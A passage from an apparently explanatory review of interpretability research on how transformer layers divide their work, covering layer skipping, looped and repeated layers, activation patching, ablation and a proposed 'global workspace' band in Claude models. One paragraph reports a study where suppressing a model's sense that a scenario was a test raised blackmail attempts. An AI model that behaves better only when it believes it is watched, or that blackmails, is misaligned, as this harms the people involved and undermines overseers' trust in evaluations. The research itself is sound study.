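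Later layers can also compensate for a skipped layer, which researchers call self-repair. To look for it, Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder to read a prediction from each layer of the tabular models. They skipped one layer and followed the prediction through the rest of the network. When they skipped a middle or late layer, accuracy often dropped at the next layer and then recovered, but it generally did not recover when they skipped the first layer.

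Measuring only the final prediction would have missed the temporary drop. The prediction may have recovered because the later layers changed their behavior when something was missing, or because they made the same improvements they make in every run. Applying the relative-change formula to those layers would help distinguish these explanations, because their updates change only if their behavior does.

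Redundancy and self-repair make skipping single layers a poor test of a whole band. Skipping the entire band isn't a good test either, because L38 to L92 includes more than half of a model's layers, and removing that many from anywhere would almost certainly ruin the output. A fairer test is to remove shorter runs of equal length inside and outside the band and compare the damage. Runs that include the first layer still need separate treatment.

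### Whether the task explains the disagreement

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) place reasoning much later in the network than the other studies would suggest. They skipped each layer of a model that accepts both images and text, then measured its error rate on text-only math problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH500. Skipping layers in the last third raised the error rate most, while skipping early layers had comparatively little effect.

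To locate visual processing, they instead took pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as the text they contained, and swapped the image tokens' activations at one layer. Swapping affected simple recognition most in the first third of the network, while its effect on reading text, locating objects and counting extended into the middle third. Swapping stops having an effect once other tokens have received the image's information, whereas skipping a layer tests what that layer adds. The contrast between early vision and late reasoning may therefore come partly from the difference in method.

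| Study | Models and input | What the researchers measured | Where the largest effects were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2 and Pythia, general text | Next-token predictions | First and last layers |
| *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* | Llama 3.1 70B, math problems | Later layers' updates at later tokens | First half |
| Siji and colleagues | Protein models, amino-acid sequences | Later layers' updates at other positions | Early to middle layers, except in ESM3 |
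| Balef and colleagues | Tabular models, classification | Quality of the final prediction | Early layers |
| Li and colleagues | Vision-language model, math problems | Errors in the final answer | Last third |

The task can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama study and the vision-language study both used GSM8K but measured different things. The Llama study also found that late layers matter for the current token, and a model that writes out its solution needs every token to be right. Suppose that skipping a late layer introduces a fatal mistake at 1% of tokens. A 200-token solution then has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, while a one-token answer has a 99% chance. Late layers could therefore be crucial for written solutions even if they add almost nothing that later tokens use directly.

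This could also help explain an earlier result that *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* cites. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but the same did not hold for math. Math may be sensitive to missing layers partly because its answers are longer.

But the length of answers doesn't explain why the early layers mattered so little in the vision-language model, since damage to an early layer also affects every token. Grouping layers into thirds could hide a single critical layer at the start, and Li and colleagues treat the thirds only as a reference frame. They found separate support for the later layers by freezing parts of the model during reinforcement learning. Freezing the middle or last third removed most of the gains from training, while freezing the first third had a much weaker effect. This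 shows where training has to change the weights, which may differ from where the finished model does its reasoning.

The task and the measurement also don't explain why ESM3 differed from other protein models, since all were given the same kind of sequences and the same test. To find out how much each factor contributes, researchers would need to skip the same layers of one model and measure the effect on later updates, single-token answers and written solutions.

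### Running the same layers many times

Looped models repeat their layers by design, so they can do more computation without more weights. Balef and colleagues trained a looped tabular model with one layer, which they ran up to six times. It performed almost as well as a model with six different layers, and clearly better than a model that ran one layer once. This suggests that different layers in these small tabular models perform similar computations. But the looped model's layer was trained to be repeated, so the result doesn't mean that one layer of the ordinary six-layer model could replace the other five.

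Looped language models still divide their work into stages. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four of them on 256 GSM8K problems. In three of the models, each layer's activation soon became nearly the same on every pass. These activations differed between layers, so the residual stream went through a repeating cycle. In the fourth model, Ouro, the activations kept drifting even after many more passes.

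Part of the reason is that the stable models feed the original input back in on every pass. Suppose the stream is a single number x, and each pass replaces it with 0.5x + 1. Starting from 0, it becomes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, where another pass would change nothing. Convergence requires the multiplier on x to be below 1 in size, because a larger one would amplify any difference from one pass to the next. In real models, the multiplier is a matrix, and its spectral radius must be below 1. Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.45 to 0.52 in three models that other researchers had converted from ordinary ones. This calculation ignores the nonlinear parts of the layers, so it only partly explains the stability.

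Blayney and colleagues then compared how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens at each step, and what they could read from the residual stream. In many of the looped models, a single pass went through much the same stages, in the same order, as the full depth of an ordinary model. In the converted models, separate layers before and after the loop handled the first and last stages, and the loop repeated the middle ones. Huginn-0125, however, had stages unlike those of any ordinary model they knew of. They attribute this to repeated normalization, which prevents massive activations from forming.

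The repeated stages suggest that a layer's role depends on its place in a cycle as well as on how many layers came before it. A workspace in such a model could appear as several short bands, one per pass. But the evidence is limited to attention patterns and readouts, which don't establish how much the output depends on each stage.

### Searching for a block worth repeating

Repeating layers in a finished model is riskier, because those layers never learned to process their own output. David Noel Ng nevertheless found blocks that improve test scores when they run twice. His method, RYS ("Repeat Your Self"), changes no weights. In 2024, he repeated seven middle layers of a model based on Qwen2-72B, and the result took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. He had chosen the block using difficult math questions and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, without using the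 leaderboard's benchmarks. Five of the leaderboard's six scores rose by 0.3% to 17.7% over the original model's, one fell by about 2%, and the average rose by 2.6%.

Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, tried repeating blocks of adjacent layers in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers and therefore 2,080 possible blocks. To repeat layers 24 to 34, counting from zero, the model runs layers 0 to 34, returns to layer 24, and continues from there to the end. Ng scored the candidates on just 16 math questions and 16 emotional scenarios. The best single block was layers 24 to 34, which raised the math score by 0.120 and the emotional score by 0.090.

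He also measured 3,024 combinations of several blocks, and trained a model on the results to predict the scores of two million more. From each method, he took about 100 of the best candidates, 397 in all, and tested them again on 120 math questions and 139 emotional scenarios. Four blocks gave the best trade-off between higher scores and extra computation:

| Layers repeated | Extra layers to run | Change in math score | Change in emotional score |
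|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | +0.018 | +0.095 |
| 31 to 33 | 3 | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 30 to 34 | 5 | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 26 to 33 | 8 | +0.028 | +0.101 |

The longest of these blocks runs from about L42 to L53. It is within the range of Claude's workspace band but would fill only about a fifth of it.

The math gains are much smaller than the 0.120 from the search. Gains are likely to shrink somewhat when a researcher picks the best of thousands of options using 16 questions, and the larger test also had a different mix of questions. The emotional scores are less consistent than they look. When Ng repeated single layers during the search, none raised the score on the 16 scenarios by more than 0.013, but repeating layer 33 raised the score on the 139 scenarios by 0.095. The small test therefore did little to show which single layer would do well on the larger one.

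Ng interprets the results as evidence of a circuit around layers 30 to 34 that performs a complete reasoning operation. The table gives only weak support for this, because layer 33 alone provides 94% of the largest emotional gain. The math questions ask for square roots, cube roots and products, which cover a narrow part of reasoning. Ng also used the larger tests to choose the final four blocks. Those tests contain the same two kinds of task as the search, so they don't show how the blocks affect this model's other abilities. The leaderboard result for the older model is better evidence of a general improvement.

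Ng's explanation for why repetition works in the middle is more plausible. If a block's output resembles its input, the model can run the block again without feeding it unfamiliar input. He looked for such a region by comparing activations for two English texts and their Chinese translations. From about layer 10 to layer 50, texts with the same content had more similar activations than texts in the same language. Four texts are too few to locate the region's edges, and the region is much wider than the blocks that gave the best results. The explanation also implies that repeating a layer doesn't test its importance, because a layer that converts tokens into a new form may be essential but still do harm when it runs twice.

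Other repetition experiments have favored different layers. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, duplicated only the attention part of each layer and found that repeating the initial layers once or twice often improved performance considerably. Repeating early MLPs may work less well than repeating early attention, which could explain the difference from Ng's results, but a direct comparison would have to duplicate attention alone and whole layers in the same model.

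XpressAI's *Qwen3.8 27B RYS GGUF* applied Ng's method to a newer model by repeating layers 16 to 19, which are earlier than any of Ng's four blocks. The model's score rose by 11.76 points on a small reasoning test. On a test of 1,006 cases, the gain was only 0.60 points and was not statistically significant. The emotional score fell slightly.

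## Testing the band by changing what its layers carry

Skipping a layer removes what that layer adds, but leaves what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. To learn whether the output depends on the stream's contents at some depth, a researcher has to change those contents and run the later layers on the result. Activation patching replaces all or part of an activation with the corresponding values from another input. Directional ablation removes only the component of an activation along a chosen direction.

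### How activation patching works

For example, the test can use two prompts with the same number of tokens, one asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in and the other asking the same about the Colosseum.

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activation at every layer and position.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the scores of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and position put in the saved Eiffel Tower activation.
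4. Let the later layers run as usual and measure how far the answer has moved toward "Paris".
5. Repeat for every layer and position.

A common measure is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". If this difference is 6 on the first prompt, −4 on the second and 1 after the patch, the patch has moved the difference by 5 of the 10 points between the two runs, so its effect is 0.5.

Two patches have an effect of 1 in any model. Replacing the landmark's activations before the first layer is the same as typing the other landmark, and replacing the last token's activation after the final layer swaps in the other prompt's finished prediction. The informative result is the depth at which patching the landmark stops working and patching the last token starts to work, because the information must have moved between those positions by then.

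### Causal tracing and two warnings about it

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where GPT models recall facts. They gave a model a statement such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they restored one activation at a time. Restoring a middle-layer activation at the last token of the landmark's name often brought back much of the prediction. To separate the MLPs from attention, they restored the outputs of about ten neighboring layers together, and found that the MLPs had more effect than attention at that token. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs store facts, and built a method that changes a fact by rewriting one of those MLPs.

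Restoring an activation tests whether it is enough to recover the answer, not whether the model depends on it. If a model stores the same fact at two positions, restoring either one can recover the answer, while corrupting either one alone changes nothing.

In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing finds the best place to edit. They edited facts at different layers of GPT-J and found almost no relation between a layer's tracing effect for a fact and the success of an edit there. The choice of layer predicted success far better. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing effect helped predict success a little, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor. The tracing and editing results can both be right, because an edit works if it puts the new fact into the stream before later layers use it. Many layers are early enough to do that, including ones that played little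 part in recalling the old fact.

Zhang and Nanda, also in 2023, warned about restoring several layers at once. They found that patching a sliding window of layers gave a more pronounced peak than adding up the effects of patching each layer separately. Suppose layers 14 to 18 each restore a fifth of some signal, and the answer returns only when at least four-fifths of the signal is back. Patching any single layer then has no effect, while patching a window of five layers has a full effect, but only when the window is centered on layer 15, 16 or 17. The graph would show a sharp peak three layers wide, although five layers contribute equally. Zhang and Nanda also found that corrupting the subject with random noise and swapping in a different subject could point to different locations in the same model, perhaps because noise produces activations unlike those that normally occur in the model.

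Most interventions on the workspace band change many layers at every token position, so the warning about windows applies here too. A successful intervention shows that some layers in the range matter, but not that all of them do.

### Changing one concept at a time

Patching a whole activation changes everything it carries. Directional ablation is narrower. If v is a direction of length 1, the ablated activation is

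h′ = h − (h·v)v

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Anything the model stores at right angles to v is unchanged.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mostly uses a swap, which removes one concept and inserts another with equal strength. Let v₁ and v₂ be the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The swap writes the part of the activation h that lies in their plane as a weighted sum of v₁ and v₂, then exchanges the two weights. For example, let v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (5, 0, 7). The weights are 5 for "spider" and 0 for "ant", and exchanging them gives (3, 4, 7). The third coordinate, which belongs to neither concept, stays the same. The dot product h·v₂ would have given 3 for "ant" even though h contains no "ant", because the two vectors overlap.

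On the 50 two-step questions mentioned earlier, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the intermediate concept for a random one from the same category. The answer that fits the new concept became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

They also tested whether one swap works for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the answer whether the prompt asks for the capital, the language or the continent. Across 16 such templates about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. The swap failed most often when the original concept's vector was only weakly active beforehand. The model may therefore handle small numbers outside the J-space, or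 it may represent them along directions that the J-lens identifies incorrectly.

A swap along J-lens vectors can't show whether other directions would have worked as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They split this direction into a J-space part, which typically held 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 two-step prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but kept the concept's J-space values the same as in the normal run, the rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

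This is some of the best evidence that later layers use the content that the lens reads. But it concerns which directions matter and gives little information about where the band begins or ends.

The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the J-lens readout. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. An intervention on the J-space can therefore have no effect even when the stream contains the relevant information and the output depends on it.

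### Removing the ten strongest directions

For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, so that the ablation would affect the model's reasoning more than its choice of next word. The light, medium and heavy versions cover different ranges of layers. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy to near zero on two-step questions, where Sonnet 4.5 normally makes almost no mistakes. On ordinary text, most next-token predictions changed much less.

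The effects on 14 tasks were very uneven:

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even with heavy ablation | MMLU, picking the odd one out, finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging grammar (CoLA) |
| Falls well below the normal score of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia from memory (TriviaQA), analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, summarizing, translating, writing sonnets |
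| Depends on the format | GSM8K math problems, which suffer much less when the model writes out its steps |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs the J-space to work with inferred content, but not to classify text or extract answers from it. The GSM8K result fits this well, because a model that writes down an intermediate value no longer has to carry it internally.

In all five unaffected tasks, the model chooses from a few options or copies from a passage, whereas most of the badly affected tasks require it to produce its own words. This difference could also explain part of the pattern. The ablation spares likely next tokens but can still remove a word the model plans to use several tokens later, which would harm a sonnet or a translation even if the model interpreted the task correctly. This accounts less convincingly for the results on the two-step questions, whose answers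 are short, and on the math problems, where the ablation does less damage in the format that requires more writing. Giving the model the same trivia questions with and without answer options would separate the two explanations.

The experiment included a control that removed random directions over the medium range of layers. Random directions normally hold very little of an activation. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, ten random directions contain on average 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of its squared length. The ten strongest J-lens directions contain more because the researchers select them for their strength. Unless the random change is scaled up to the same size, the control may have a smaller effect simply because it removes less. Gurnee and colleagues matched the size of the controls to the size of the ablation in their experiments on reports of experience.

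Even with a perfect control, the three strengths would not test the band's edges, because changing the range changes both how many layers are ablated and where they are. Testing the edges requires ranges of equal length inside and outside the band. We would also learn little from ablating J-lens directions before L38, because the vectors there occupy a small subspace and may not capture what the stream contains.

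A smaller experiment does compare ranges of similar length, though both are inside the band. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one, and kept 63 cases that it normally answered correctly under both instructions. Removing "France" at L75 to L92 made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it at L38 to L54 hardly affected the model's answers when it was asked to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was asked to name a different one. An equally large change to another concept of the same kind had a smaller effect.

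The early part of the band therefore seems to hold the concept in a form the model can use to avoid the word, while the late part holds something closer to an intention to say it. Treating L38 to L92 as a single unit would miss this difference.

Ablation is also harder to interpret when researchers study text that the model writes. In a scenario that gives Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and related words throughout the workspace layers. The share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* suggests a simpler explanation, that the ablation may have stopped the model from writing those words and so made it less likely to act on the idea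 that it was in a test. The reviewer still expects some real effect, partly because the model never attempted blackmail in the normal runs, even when it did not mention a test.

### Two tests that do not depend on the lens

The arithmetic prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" allows a more precise test, because the model has to compute 21 before 42 and 42 before 49. The J-lens readout in Opus 4.5 follows that order. To check it without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first sum was some other number, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the stream at a single layer. They repeated this at each layer and for each of the three values:

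| Value replaced | Where the patch changes the answer |
|---|---|
| 21, the first sum | Around L71 |
| 42, the product | Around L79 |
| 49, the answer | Only in the last few layers |

The patch for 21 had no effect well before or well after L71. In the earlier layers, the model probably hasn't computed the sum at that position yet, so later layers can still write the correct value. By the later layers, the multiplication has already used the sum, so changing it no longer matters. The patch works in the layers between, where the model has computed the sum but the multiplication hasn't used it yet.

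The match with the J-lens is strong evidence because the two methods find their directions differently. The reviewer also found it persuasive, but noted that the steps may look more separate than they are because several layers probably lie between neighboring measurements. L71 and L79 are only about two steps apart among the 25 sampled layers. None of the three patches changed the answer much before L71, so the experiment supports a sequence of steps late in the network but doesn't test the onset at L38.

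Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 support the same sequence. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answers differed because different steps remained after each swap. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the first addition happens outside the J-space. But they made these swaps only in the upper half of the network, so the model might instead have finished the addition before that point.

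The experiment with blended countries, described earlier, is the main test of L38 that doesn't need the lens. For a blend of countries A and B, let h_A and h_B be the activations for the unblended countries at the same layer and position. The position of the blended activation h on the line between them is

share = (h − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer, so larger activations in later layers cannot alone explain the abrupt switch from about L38.

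An average share of 0.5 for an evenly balanced blend could mean that every activation is halfway between the two countries, or that half have settled on A and half on B. Gurnee and colleagues checked individual sentences and found the second pattern, with most settled on one country by the middle of the band. Janiak and colleagues had already found abrupt boundaries of this kind in middle layers when they moved gradually from one input to another.

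However, an abrupt switch doesn't require a special layer. Suppose each layer changes a share of x to 3x² − 2x³, which pushes values below 0.5 slightly toward 0 and values above 0.5 slightly toward 1. Before the first layer, the blend has to change by 0.80 for the share to go from 0.1 to 0.9. Over five identical layers, the required change falls to 0.61, 0.43, 0.30, 0.20 and then 0.13, so a gradual slope becomes a fairly sharp step. The measured narrowing from L21 to L42 could come from gradual steepening like this.

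The blending experiment changes the input and measures activations inside the model, so it shows that the middle layers behave distinctively but not that the output depends on them. To test whether it does, a researcher could replace an activation that had settled on France with one that had settled on China, and see at which layers the swap changes the rest of the text to match.

### When a readable concept has no effect

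Swaps have failed in some smaller models even where the concept was readable. A preregistered study, whose tests and thresholds were fixed in advance, fitted a J-lens to two GPT-2 models and three Qwen3 models and gave each of them 90 two-step questions. It then swapped the intermediate concept in the questions that the model had answered correctly:

| Model | Correct answers | Intermediate readable | Answer changed by the swap |
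|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 8 | 7 | 3 (38%) |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 28 | 14 | 11 (39%) |
| Qwen3 base, 1.7 billion | 37 | 26 | 18 (49%) |

In GPT-2, the intermediate concept was readable in 13 of 22 cases, but no swap worked. The clearest comparison is between the larger GPT-2 and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, because the concept was readable in about half of the questions in both. Swaps changed 0 of 15 answers in the larger GPT-2 and 11 of 28 in the Qwen3 model. If swaps worked equally often in the two models, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The differences among the Qwen3 models are too small to interpret with so few questions.

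Despite the zero, GPT-2 may use the intermediate concept along a direction that its J-lens misses. The J-lens's top directions captured no more of GPT-2's activations than chance would predict, whereas in the Qwen3 models they captured about twice as much as chance. GPT-2 also answered only 8% to 17% of the questions correctly, and it may have got some of those right by association, without working through the steps. Mean-difference patches, which do not use the lens, could help separate these explanations.

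Successful swaps can also be misleading. In the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate concept in factual questions changed the answers somewhat. But swapping the answer itself worked better throughout, whereas in Claude swapping the intermediate worked better in part of the band. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and that the model's representations of countries and capitals were related in a simple way. Suppose the direction for "Paris" is f + k, where f is the direction for France and k is the direction for being a capital city, and the direction for "Beijing" is c + k, where c is the direction for China. Replacing f with c then changes the answer from Paris to Beijing, even though the model never looked up a country's capital.

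Comparing the effects of swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer at every layer helps rule this out. If the model works in steps, the intermediate swap should take effect at earlier layers than the answer swap, as it does in Claude. The successful Qwen3 swaps in the small-model study need the same comparison before they can count as evidence of two-step reasoning.

On Qwen 3.6 27B, the multilingual and typo tests worked for both reading and swapping, and swaps had a weak effect on which item the model said it was thinking of. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. The reviewer thinks mistakes in the replication or a less capable model could be the cause. These are the two tests that require the model to plan or calculate several steps ahead, so it remains unclear how far Claude's results apply to other models.

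The layer where a concept is most readable may not be the best one to change, even when changing it works. In the self-published study *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, Henry (2026) examined 17 concepts, such as negation, sentiment and deception, in 26 models. For each pair of model and concept, he found the region of layers where activations with and without the concept were farthest apart. He also found where the concept's direction stopped rotating from layer to layer, which was just past that region. In 304 of 442 pairs, or 69%, ablating the concept at this later point did more damage than ablating it where the separation peaked. For negation in GPT-2 XL, ablation at the peak left 59% of the original separation, and ablation one layer after the region ended left 31%.

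A plausible reason is that the layers around the peak are still building the concept, so they can restore some of what the ablation removes, and less is restored once the direction has settled. But a later ablation also leaves fewer layers to repair the damage, so it would do more damage even if nothing special happened at that point. Also ablating two, three and four layers later would show whether the damage levels off or keeps growing.

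The negation figures measure how well activations still separate the concept, not whether the model's answers changed. The 442 pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same models and concepts, and Henry reports that none of his seven preregistered predictions was simply confirmed. The later point did more damage in 74% of pairs for models with standard multi-head attention and 64% for models whose attention heads share some of their weights, but in only 44% for Gemma models. Moving one layer past the most readable one is therefore unreliable, so a researcher who wants to change a model's behavior has to test the neighboring layers directly.

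## Why a middle band might appear

Swaps and ablations show that later layers use some of what the middle layers carry, but not why a run of middle layers should differ from the rest. Researchers have offered several explanations based on what the model does with its layers, and another based on the lens and how models are trained. More than one could be true, since a model could refine its prediction gradually and also keep intermediate results in a shared format. But the explanations differ on where a band should start, how sharp its edges should be and what would move them, so experiments can distinguish between them.

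### A shared format for intermediate results

Gurnee and colleagues explain the band as a workspace where many parts of the model write intermediate results and many others read them. The idea comes from the global neuronal workspace, a theory of the human brain that Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed. In this theory, processors for vision, language or movement work in parallel and mostly separately. The workspace connects them by selecting a piece of information and making it available to all of them.

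A shared format would save a model a lot of learning. Suppose that 20 circuits (groups of attention heads and neurons that do one job together) can produce the concept "basketball", and 30 others can use it. If each pair of a producing circuit and a using circuit had its own way to represent the concept, the model would have to learn 600 representations. If all 50 circuits used the same direction in the residual stream, each would only have to learn that direction.

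*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. It includes the review discussed earlier, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda compares a shared direction to a clear interface between the parts of a computer program and suggests how training could settle on one. Any direction would work if all the circuits agreed on it, but each training example involves only a few circuits and may reinforce a fairly arbitrary direction. Because the model often ends up saying the concept, many of the updates lean slightly toward the direction of the matching output token. Over time, the components in that direction add up while the others cancel out.

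Over many updates, a small consistent movement can outgrow a larger random one. Suppose each update moves the direction by 0.1 toward the output token's direction and by 1 in a random direction. After 10,000 updates, the consistent movement adds up to 1,000, but the random movement adds up to only about 100, because n random steps of length 1 end up about √n from the start.

This would explain why a lens built from the vocabulary can read the middle layers. It would also explain a middle band, since the earliest layers have few fully formed concepts for later circuits to use, and the last layers have few circuits left to read them. Nanda expects exceptions. If only one circuit produces a concept and only one other circuit reads it, the two may use a private direction that no general lens would find.

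The best evidence for a shared format is that a single swap, such as "France" for "China", can change the answers to several questions. Gurnee and colleagues also scored attention heads on how strongly and faithfully they copy information. Some heads, which they call broadcast heads, copied J-lens vectors better on average than they copied several other kinds of vector.

In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find this evidence inconclusive. The J-lens selects vectors that affect the output, so those vectors should be unusually influential even if each works through its own mechanism. An average score could also hide heads that each copy only a fragment of the J-space. Butlin and colleagues think the paper shows that some representations are available for report and reasoning. They treat it as a separate claim that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms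 that control what enters and what effects it has. They see signs of this in multi-step reasoning, where earlier contents shape later ones, but nobody has yet explained how information gets into the workspace.

If the concepts used in arithmetic and those used in creative writing depend on separate mechanisms, each set could start and end at different layers, and averaging over many texts would merge them into one band. The two or three overlapping bands in Qwen 3.6 27B would be consistent with this. To test it, a researcher could insert different kinds of concepts at every layer and record the earliest layer from which several unrelated tasks can use each one. If there is a single workspace, that layer should be roughly the same for all of them.

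### Ignition, recurrence and the comparison with the brain

The brain theory also predicts that information enters a workspace through a sudden jump in activity, called ignition. When a stimulus is strong enough for a person to notice it, brain activity amplifies itself after about 250 milliseconds and spreads to many regions. A weaker stimulus causes only a local wave of activity that soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus can produce either outcome on different trials.

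In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache wrote that Anthropic had not established ignition in Claude. They proposed showing a model a stimulus at different strengths, such as an image at different contrasts. With ignition, the J-space representation should switch on at a threshold, while activations in earlier layers should rise steadily. Anthropic then added the experiment with blended countries, where later layers settled on one country, and Dehaene and Naccache count this in favor of the comparison. But gradual sharpening over many ordinary layers could produce the same switch without a workspace.

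Testing for competition between concepts would be more demanding. If the workspace has limited room, one concept should keep another out. Anthropic found that holding a concept in mind while doing arithmetic made Claude's performance moderately worse, but a second instruction could be distracting even if room isn't limited. Competition inside the band would be supported if a second concept is readable and usable before the band's onset but disappears after it when the first concept is present.

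The main feature of the brain's workspace that a transformer lacks is recurrence. In the brain, loops between regions keep the contents of the workspace active, while a transformer runs through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest two partial substitutes. Successive layers could stand in for successive moments, and when a model generates text, its output becomes part of its input.

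The lack of loops limits how global a transformer's workspace can be. If a concept first appears after layer 40, layers 1 to 40 can't use it at that token or any later one, unless the model writes it in its output. A circuit that needs the concept must therefore be after layer 40 or have a second copy there. The deeper a concept appears, the fewer layers can respond to it, so the architecture itself causes some fading toward the end of the network. The start of a middle band is therefore better evidence for a workspace than its end.

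Another criticism is that the workspace hypothesis can be made to fit results that seem to contradict it. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items, while the J-space held about 25 active vectors. Dehaene and Naccache replied that many of these vectors probably describe the same object or scene, and later analyses found far fewer separate ideas. Their reply may well be correct, but the brain theory never specified a number for transformers, so finding 25 could not have refuted it. Nanda takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain. He grants that it seemed to produce useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the results are known.

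Some of the proposed experiments could count against the hypothesis. One adapts a test from research on conditioning, in which people and animals learn to connect two events separated by a delay. Researchers give the model sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of other words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". If the J-space carries information across the gap, ablating it should impair the model's prediction of the last word only when there is a gap. Preliminary results match this prediction, but they concern distance between tokens. Repeating the ablation over equally long runs of layers inside and outside the band would provide more evidence about the band itself.

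### Composing meaning, then predicting words

Cheng and colleagues propose that early layers combine words into the meaning of a passage, and later layers turn that meaning into a prediction. This explanation doesn't require a shared store. The representation would be richest in the middle layers, after the model has combined the words but before it has narrowed the representation to what it needs to predict the next one. After "The capital of France is", a prediction needs little more than "Paris", while a full representation of the sentence would also include its grammar, topic and style.

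Their main evidence is the peak in intrinsic dimension, which disappears when the words are shuffled. Cheng and Antonello added evidence from brain scans in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024). Researchers can train a simple model to predict a person's brain activity from a language model's activations for the same text, and intermediate layers usually give the best predictions. Cheng and Antonello found that how well a layer predicted brain activity corresponded closely to its intrinsic dimension. They also found that the first phase, in which the model composes meaning, shrank into fewer layers as training continued.

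The link with brain activity, like other matches between depth profiles, is fairly weak evidence about the cause. The change during training is more useful because it gives a testable prediction. If the workspace band begins where composition ends, its onset should also move to earlier layers as training goes on. Pythia's training checkpoints are public, so researchers could fit a J-lens to each one and track both the onset and the dimension peak. If the peak moved but the onset didn't, that would suggest two separate phenomena.

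The dimension peak usually ended by about 60% of depth, while the workspace band in Claude continues to L92, so the two ranges match poorly. Different models may have different profiles. But if both ranges held in a single model, the workspace would include much of the phase that is supposed to turn meaning into predictions. That is plausible for arithmetic, where Claude was still working out intermediate values after L70. Composition could therefore help explain why a band starts without explaining why it lasts so long.

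### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues base their explanation on attention. The weights that an attention head gives to the tokens it can see always add up to 1, so a head with no useful information to add must still put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token. If a head gives that token 95% of its weight, and the token contributes almost nothing, only the remaining 5% brings in information from the rest of the text.

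In the Mix-Compress-Refine account, early layers mix information broadly between tokens. Middle layers compress the representations, and their attention mixes little, so they mainly work on what each position already holds. Late layers selectively refine the representations for the prediction. This could explain why text embeddings often work best when they come from intermediate layers, while text generation benefits from the full depth.

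In the workspace account, attention has to carry the workspace's contents between positions in the middle layers so that the whole text can use them. Mix-Compress-Refine, however, has little mixing in those layers. Both accounts could be partly right if a few heads broadcast these contents while most heads attend mainly to the first token. A researcher could test this by blocking attention to every token except the first and the current one, a few middle layers at a time. If accuracy on multi-step questions collapses, the middle layers depend on more mixing than Mix-Compress-Refine suggests.

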